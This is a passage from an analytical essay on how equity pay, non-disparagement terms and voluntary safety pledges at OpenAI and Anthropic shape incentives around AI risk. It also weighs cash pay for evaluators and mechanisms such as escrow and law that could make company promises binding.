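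Many OpenAI employees had been expecting to sell some of their equity soon. Investors led by Thrive Capital were preparing to buy it at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and Altman's firing put the deal in doubt. Suppose an employee hoped to sell $2 million of equity, and Altman's return would raise the chance of the sale from 30 to 90 percent. His return would then raise the employee's expected proceeds from the sale by $1.2 million.

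So employees had a strong financial reason to sign, but they may have had other reasons too. The board had given them little explanation for firing Altman. Many admired him or feared that the company would fall apart without him. Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired him, later said that some employees were also afraid to oppose him. Some may also have signed just to avoid standing out, since almost all their colleagues were signing.

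Microsoft's offer makes the letter even harder to interpret. Its chief technology officer promised OpenAI's employees jobs with matching pay. Employees who believed this had less to lose financially from the company's collapse than the canceled share sale suggests. The offer also made their threat to leave more credible, because they could now sign without risking unemployment.

Comparing signing rates between employees who had a lot of equity for sale and those who had little could help separate these motives, but more than 90 percent of employees signed, which leaves few non-signers to study. Even a clear difference might reflect loyalty, since employees who had been there longer tended to have more equity and to know Altman better.

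The letter also wasn't a clear choice between money and safety. Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed as interim chief executive, said the board had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. An employee could have thought the board handled the firing badly and still wanted OpenAI to be more careful.

The episode is still a warning for anyone designing deferred pay. Equity gives employees a shared interest in the company's value, and they can defend that interest together. If a board stopped a release for safety reasons and the share price fell, employees who had to wait years to sell might resist more strongly than those who had already sold. The board would need their support to run the company.

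Staff with equity can also ask for caution. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers backed the call to pace AI development. Because such a slowdown would also apply to rivals, it would threaten a company's lead less than pausing alone would.

### Equity that depended on silence

In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing OpenAI employees could lose a great deal of vested equity if they refused to sign an agreement with a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. The agreement also barred them from revealing that promise.

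OpenAI could also apply pressure through its control over equity sales. Because it was a private company, employees usually had to wait for a sale that it organized before they could turn their equity into cash. Its documents allowed it to exclude former employees from these sales, which could leave them unable to cash out for years.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and refused to sign the company's exit agreement. He said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He expected to give up equity worth about $1.7 million, roughly 85 percent of his family's wealth.

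After the report, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that contained such terms. OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released most of them from their promise not to criticize the company. Kokotajlo kept his equity.

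His refusal is good evidence of his own motives, because he expected it to cost him most of what he owned, but it is weak evidence about the average employee. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people signed, or how many of them would have criticized the company if they had been free to. Outsiders could not tell whether a former employee had no complaints or was keeping quiet to protect their equity, so silence before May 2024 was weak evidence that former employees thought OpenAI was safe.

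The terms worked much like a malus, except that employees could lose equity for speaking out rather than for taking risks. The case suggests that a malus for safety failures would be possible, at least while employees have no easy way to sell. It also shows the danger of letting a company alone decide who loses equity. The company could punish critics on the pretext of enforcing a safety rule, which is another reason to leave that decision to an independent inquiry.

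A stock market listing gives a company less leverage over former employees. Once Anthropic's lock-up ends, for example, its former employees can sell vested shares without waiting for the company to organize a sale. That makes it easier for them to criticize Anthropic, but also harder for Anthropic to recover equity from someone who behaved recklessly.

### Should risk evaluators receive cash?

The same conflict affects current employees who judge whether a company's models are safe. Suppose an evaluator owns $10 million of shares and finds a problem that would delay a major release. If the delay lowered the share price by 5 percent, reporting the problem would cost the evaluator $500,000. Critics of this arrangement want companies to pay evaluators in cash, so that a warning would not reduce the value of their pay.

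A large developer could afford to pay evaluators in cash instead of stock. If OpenAI had 100 evaluators and replaced the average stock award of $1.5 million with the same amount in cash for each, it would spend $150 million a year, or 2.5 percent of the $6 billion it expected to spend on stock pay in 2025. The real extra cost would be lower because OpenAI would issue fewer shares.

Being paid in cash could cost evaluators much more. Anthropic's value rose about eightfold between September 2025 and its listing in November 2026. Someone who took $1.5 million in cash instead of Anthropic shares at the start of that period could have missed out on around $10 million, though new shares issued in the meantime would reduce that figure. If a company paid only its evaluators in cash, good researchers might prefer other teams.

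Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, says the strongest objection he knows of is that colleagues are more likely to believe an evaluator who recommends a pause if they can see that the evaluator holds as much equity as they do and stands to lose money too. They may also be more loyal to someone who works on the same terms than to an outsider whose pay is unaffected.

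Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and equity makes evaluators slower to warn about any model, dangerous or safe.

| | Evaluators paid in cash | Evaluators paid in equity |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of warning about a dangerous model | 90% | 60% |
| Chance of warning about a safe model | 20% | 2% |
| Chance that a model is dangerous after a warning | 33% | 77% |

If managers stop a release only when they think the model is probably dangerous, they will ignore every warning from evaluators paid in cash. They will act on warnings from evaluators with equity and stop 60 percent of dangerous models. If company rules instead require a pause after any warning, a company that pays evaluators in cash will stop 90 percent of dangerous models. It will also delay 20 percent of safe models, compared with 2 percent if its evaluators have equity.

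Greenblatt sees a key question in whether the bigger problem is that evaluators fail to raise the alarm or that everyone else fails to take it seriously. Critics of the signaling argument say a company should decide in advance what it will do at each level of risk, so that its response doesn't depend on how much a warning cost the person who gave it. This is hard to do well because nobody can foresee every danger, but the example suggests that cash works best when combined with such rules.

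Given how AI companies work, Greenblatt thinks they should ideally pay evaluators in cash. He thinks the case for normal equity would be fairly good if all evaluators were incorruptible and cared only about the good of the world. The costly signal is also less useful to outsiders, because they can't easily tell whether a warning hurts the company. Many people suspect that AI companies talk about extinction because it makes their products sound impressive.

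Some employees with equity say that it barely affects their judgment and that their friends and colleagues influence them much more. They may be right, but people are poor judges of their own biases. Paying staff in cash instead would not remove every conflict, because an evaluator who angers managers can still lose a well-paid job.

Employees who plan to give their equity away still have a conflict of interest, and donation matching can enlarge it. Canelakes reports that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in its equity donation program, and that the company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees pledge. If such an employee pledged $5 million of shares, charities would expect $20 million. A 5 percent fall in the share price would cost the charities $1 million, so even an evaluator who cared only about them would have a reason to want the price to stay high.

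Other forms of pay might keep the credibility of equity without its bias. A company could grant shares that pay out only if AI turns out to be safe and beneficial, or pay evaluators a large prize if their judgments turn out to be correct. These ideas have the same problems as other retroactive prizes, since someone has to decide years later whether a warning was correct. A prize that replaced the evaluator's salary would also exclude people without savings and leave the rest dependent on whoever supported them until the prize was paid.

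Paying evaluators in cash would achieve little if the people who could overrule them still had large equity stakes. Anthropic's trustees, who have no financial interest in the company, partly address this problem, but the directors they choose still owe duties to shareholders, according to TIME. Directors other than the founders were also among the insiders who could sell shares on the first day of trading, so the people who review the riskiest decisions may have equity.

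Switching to cash would also leave evaluators with the shares they already own. At Anthropic, the lock-up prevents many employees from selling most of their shares until spring, although the company and its underwriters exempted 315 million shares on the first day. At its next listing, a developer could make a larger exemption for evaluators and let them sell all their shares before they judge another model.

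## Have AI companies kept promises whose cost came later?

A rule that requires a company to pause after a safety warning helps only if the company follows it when a warning comes. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if the person who sincerely made it would later prefer not to carry it out.

Suppose a developer promises in 2023 to pause if its models become dangerous before its safeguards are ready. The promise helps it recruit researchers and win public trust, benefits it values at $300 million. It sees a 10 percent chance of having to pause, at a cost of $2 billion, so the promise costs $200 million on average and is worth making. In 2026 its models become dangerous and the safeguards aren't ready. The company already has the researchers and the trust. Pausing would cost it $2 billion, while breaking the promise would cost perhaps $500 million in lost reputation, so it breaks the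 promise.

The company was honest in 2023, and it is not impatient. It would have kept its promise to pause if breaking it had meant forfeiting a deposit of more than $1.5 billion. Donors who promise retroactive prizes are also tempted to break their promises, because the work they wanted is finished before they have to pay.

### OpenAI's cap on profits

When OpenAI set up a for-profit company in 2019, it capped investors' returns. The first investors could get back at most 100 times their money, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. A first investor who had put in $10 million and was already due $1 billion would have earned nothing more from a bigger victory in the AI race.

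OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025. All shareholders now own ordinary stock, and OpenAI says the new structure lets it raise capital and attract talent. In May 2025, Altman had argued that the cap made sense when one AGI project might dominate, but not with many strong competitors. The promise had also become much more expensive to keep. A hundredfold return was a remote prospect in 2019, but by 2025 OpenAI was worth about $500 billion and needed far more money from investors who wanted ordinary stock.

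The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, objects that it had previously held most of the rights to future profits. OpenAI's chair says the nonprofit now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives (Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*). The old arrangement would have paid the nonprofit most if OpenAI became enormously profitable, while ordinary shares are worth something even if it doesn't. But the profit cap was meant for the case where one company earned almost unlimited profits.

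### The pledge of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far to learning how to control AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team set up to do this. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power. Citing people who knew the team's work, Fortune reported that month that the team had never received its 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

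OpenAI said it would continue the work in its other research teams. It did not publish figures that would let outsiders check the pledge, and the wording would also make checking difficult. The 20 percent applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If its computing power has grown tenfold since then, that is 2 percent of today's total, spread over four years. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still argue that it has time to keep the pledge.

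### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, listed the safeguards its models would need at each level of capability. Anthropic wrote that if the models advanced faster than the safeguards, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer).

According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) let the company loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer heading for a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, let it weaken its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. By then Anthropic's promise already depended on what rivals did, although the company said so only in a footnote.

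In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to delay development of its most capable models if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that every leading rival is keeping catastrophic risk under control and it is not yet doing as well. It promises no delay if it is level with a careless rival. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, close contests are the most dangerous, so Anthropic has kept the promise mainly for situations in which caution requires the least sacrifice.

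Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had moved slowly. One company might also be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone, and a RAND report described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible." Anthropic's underlying argument was that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone."

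The timing fits the pattern of time inconsistency. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Anthropic had said it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Under its old policy, Anthropic would then have needed much stronger security or a pause, unless it used the policy's exception. It had dropped that promise less than a year before the requirement would have applied.

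Anthropic has since argued that slowing down should be industry-wide. Fortune (2026) reported that in June it supported a pause only if several well-funded developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions. In September its chief executive proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic would take the first alone, by giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The second step required companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and the third required coordination with authoritarian governments.

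### Promises that companies kept

Broken promises attract more attention than kept ones, so a list of famous reversals makes companies look less reliable than they are. Anthropic kept one fairly demanding promise in May 2025, when it introduced the stricter safeguards its policy required for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons, even though it wasn't sure its new model had crossed the threshold for them.

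Earlier that month, Anthropic had also made that promise slightly easier to keep by changing its security standard so that it no longer had to protect its models against sophisticated insiders. It later described the overall cost of the safeguards as reasonable.

Anthropic has also kept several less demanding promises. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to report on the risk of sabotage by every frontier model clearly more capable than that one, and it published the first such report with Claude Opus 4.6. It began working with embedded evaluators within three months of promising to. In 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had fallen short of its policy in a few other ways. A company that only wanted to appear to keep its word would have had little reason to publish such small failures.

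Anthropic gave up more when it delayed its next model by six weeks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in the same essay because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also held back general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, which delayed some launches.

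However, no earlier promise obliged Anthropic to delay, although its policy allowed it to. It is also unclear whether shareholders lost anything, since Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. Investors may have thought the delay made an accident less likely, or expected rivals to slow down too.

The record therefore includes kept promises and cases where AI companies held back to their own disadvantage, but no clear case of a frontier developer giving up its lead to keep a promise it had made years earlier. Few promises are old enough to have been tested this way.

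### Bad faith or a reasonable response to rivals?

Critics can argue that the companies benefited from their promises and dropped them before making the promised sacrifices. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic let people mistakenly believe its commitment to pause was binding. They also worry that other developers will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

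Another reading is that Anthropic learned a lone pause would do little good. If its rivals had kept going, it would have lost influence and the ability to study the most advanced models. The old policy also gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger a pause. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the revision but came to think that honesty about these limits was better than a promise Anthropic would not keep. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is harsher about the lost commitments but agrees that breaking them openly is better than breaking them silently later.

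Anthropic's later actions partly test whether its rivals were the real obstacle. If they were, it should want rules that bind them as well. In early 2026, Williams and Freund thought it was not pushing for such rules as hard as its own argument implied it should. Amodei has since asked Congress for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. This supports the more generous reading, though asking for a law is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing. The November delay is also somewhat at odds with Kaplan's argument, since Anthropic evidently thought it could do some good by slowing down unilaterally.

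Competition is a plausible reason for OpenAI to have dropped its profit cap, since rivals could offer investors unlimited returns. It is a weaker excuse for falling short of the computing pledge, because OpenAI already had rivals when it made that promise and could estimate the cost of 20 percent of the computing power it then had.

### Promises that are not yet due

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price. Canelakes reports that Anthropic describes the pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and that the founders have not decided when they will give, exactly how much, or to whom.

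If the founders keep the pledge, they personally gain less from winning. Each owns about $20 billion of stock at the offering price. A 10 percent rise would add $2 billion, of which the founder would keep $400 million and charities would get $1.6 billion. But, like employees who have pledged shares, a founder who cares about those charities still wants the whole $2 billion. The pledge could even make a founder want to win more, because someone with little personal use for another billion dollars may still see many uses for it in medicine or poverty relief.

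Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund could have a similar effect. The company has given it 846.8 million shares, 5 percent of the total, and the board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent that Anthropic's value rises above a set baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 offering price, so the first increase would come at about $124.50. With the extra shares, that 50 percent rise in the price would more than double the fund's value, from $70 billion to about $148 billion.

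Other shareholders would bear the cost of the new shares, but their gain would fall only from 50 percent to about 47 percent, which is too little to make them lose interest in winning. Like a windfall clause, the fund gives away more as profits grow, but it covers only one company, and the board can decide not to add shares.

The extra equity that OpenAI's Foundation could receive after 15 years comes from a warrant, a right to buy shares at a set price. The Foundation gets shares from the warrant only if the share price has risen to more than ten times its starting level, and it gets more of them the higher the price is above that. OpenAI has not said how many. The Foundation keeps its other shares either way.

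Like stock options, the warrant makes risky plans more attractive. Suppose it gives the Foundation 5 percent of any value above $5 trillion, ten times what OpenAI was worth in 2025. A careful plan would make OpenAI worth $5 trillion, while a reckless one has an even chance of making it worth $10 trillion or nothing. The Foundation's 26 percent stake is worth $1.3 trillion on average under either plan, but the warrant adds an average of $125 billion under the reckless one. The Foundation's directors would not receive this money, and they are supposed to put its mission first. Still, the Foundation appoints OpenAI's board and so could insist on caution, yet it would have more to spend on good causes if the reckless plan succeeded.

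Anthropic has also made a promise that directly limits its speed. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving future ones. The promise is a small burden while people still do much of the research, but it will become a larger one as AI takes over. Amodei calls it an experiment and says the period may get longer. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to achieve AI that improves itself.

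### What would make a promise binding?

A promise is only as strong as the people who can cancel it are reluctant to do so.

| How the company or founder is bound | Example | Who can change the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Founders' 80 percent pledges | Each founder |
| Company policy | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Its board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
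| Contract | OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft | Both companies together |
| Escrow | A deposit lost if the company skips its tests | Nobody, if the terms are irrevocable |
| Law | Amodei's proposed federal rules | Congress |

Contracts work well when the other side wants to enforce them. OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft would have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI declared that it had built AGI. In 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel would have to verify any such declaration, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Microsoft could protect itself because it was a party to the deal, whereas the public had no contract it could use to enforce the profit cap or the computing pledge.

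If money is held in escrow, such as the deposit with a custodian that Tan proposes, enforcement does not depend on someone being willing to sue. Anthropic's founders could also make their charitable pledges binding by irrevocably giving the shares away now, but that would not reward careful testing.

Outsiders can also supervise a company's promises. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated with OpenAI over its restructuring for nearly a year and won several changes, but they did not preserve the profit cap. In April 2026, Anthropic's trust gained the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers, but Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, in a paper described by Fortune (2026), found only three companies, including Anthropic, that had ever given guardians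 of their mission power over investors. OpenAI's arrangement had already broken down once, and the other company's failed badly.

None of these methods deals with a rival that keeps racing. Companies could make their promises conditional on rivals making the same ones, but each would then have to know what the others are doing. Anthropic concedes that it will often not know enough to tell whether its own conditions apply. Embedding evaluators at every developer would help.

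Qi finds that voluntary promises can hold if companies can observe them and detect breaches. In Qi's model, two companies that release at the same moment split the market equally. If the first to release gets 60 percent of the market, releasing just before the rival raises a company's revenue by a fifth. The prospect of losing future cooperation can deter a company from doing this, but only if it expects later releases to cooperate on, which a company that expects its next model to win the whole race does not.

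A law would solve this by binding every company at once, but Qi shows that a fixed waiting period between finishing a model and releasing it can backfire if companies are not allowed to improve the model while they wait. Each company would declare its model finished earlier, and the public would get a worse model on the same date. A minimum safety standard avoids this problem because a company gains nothing by submitting a model that fails. An American law would still leave out Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, unless China adopted similar rules or the United States could restrict their products.
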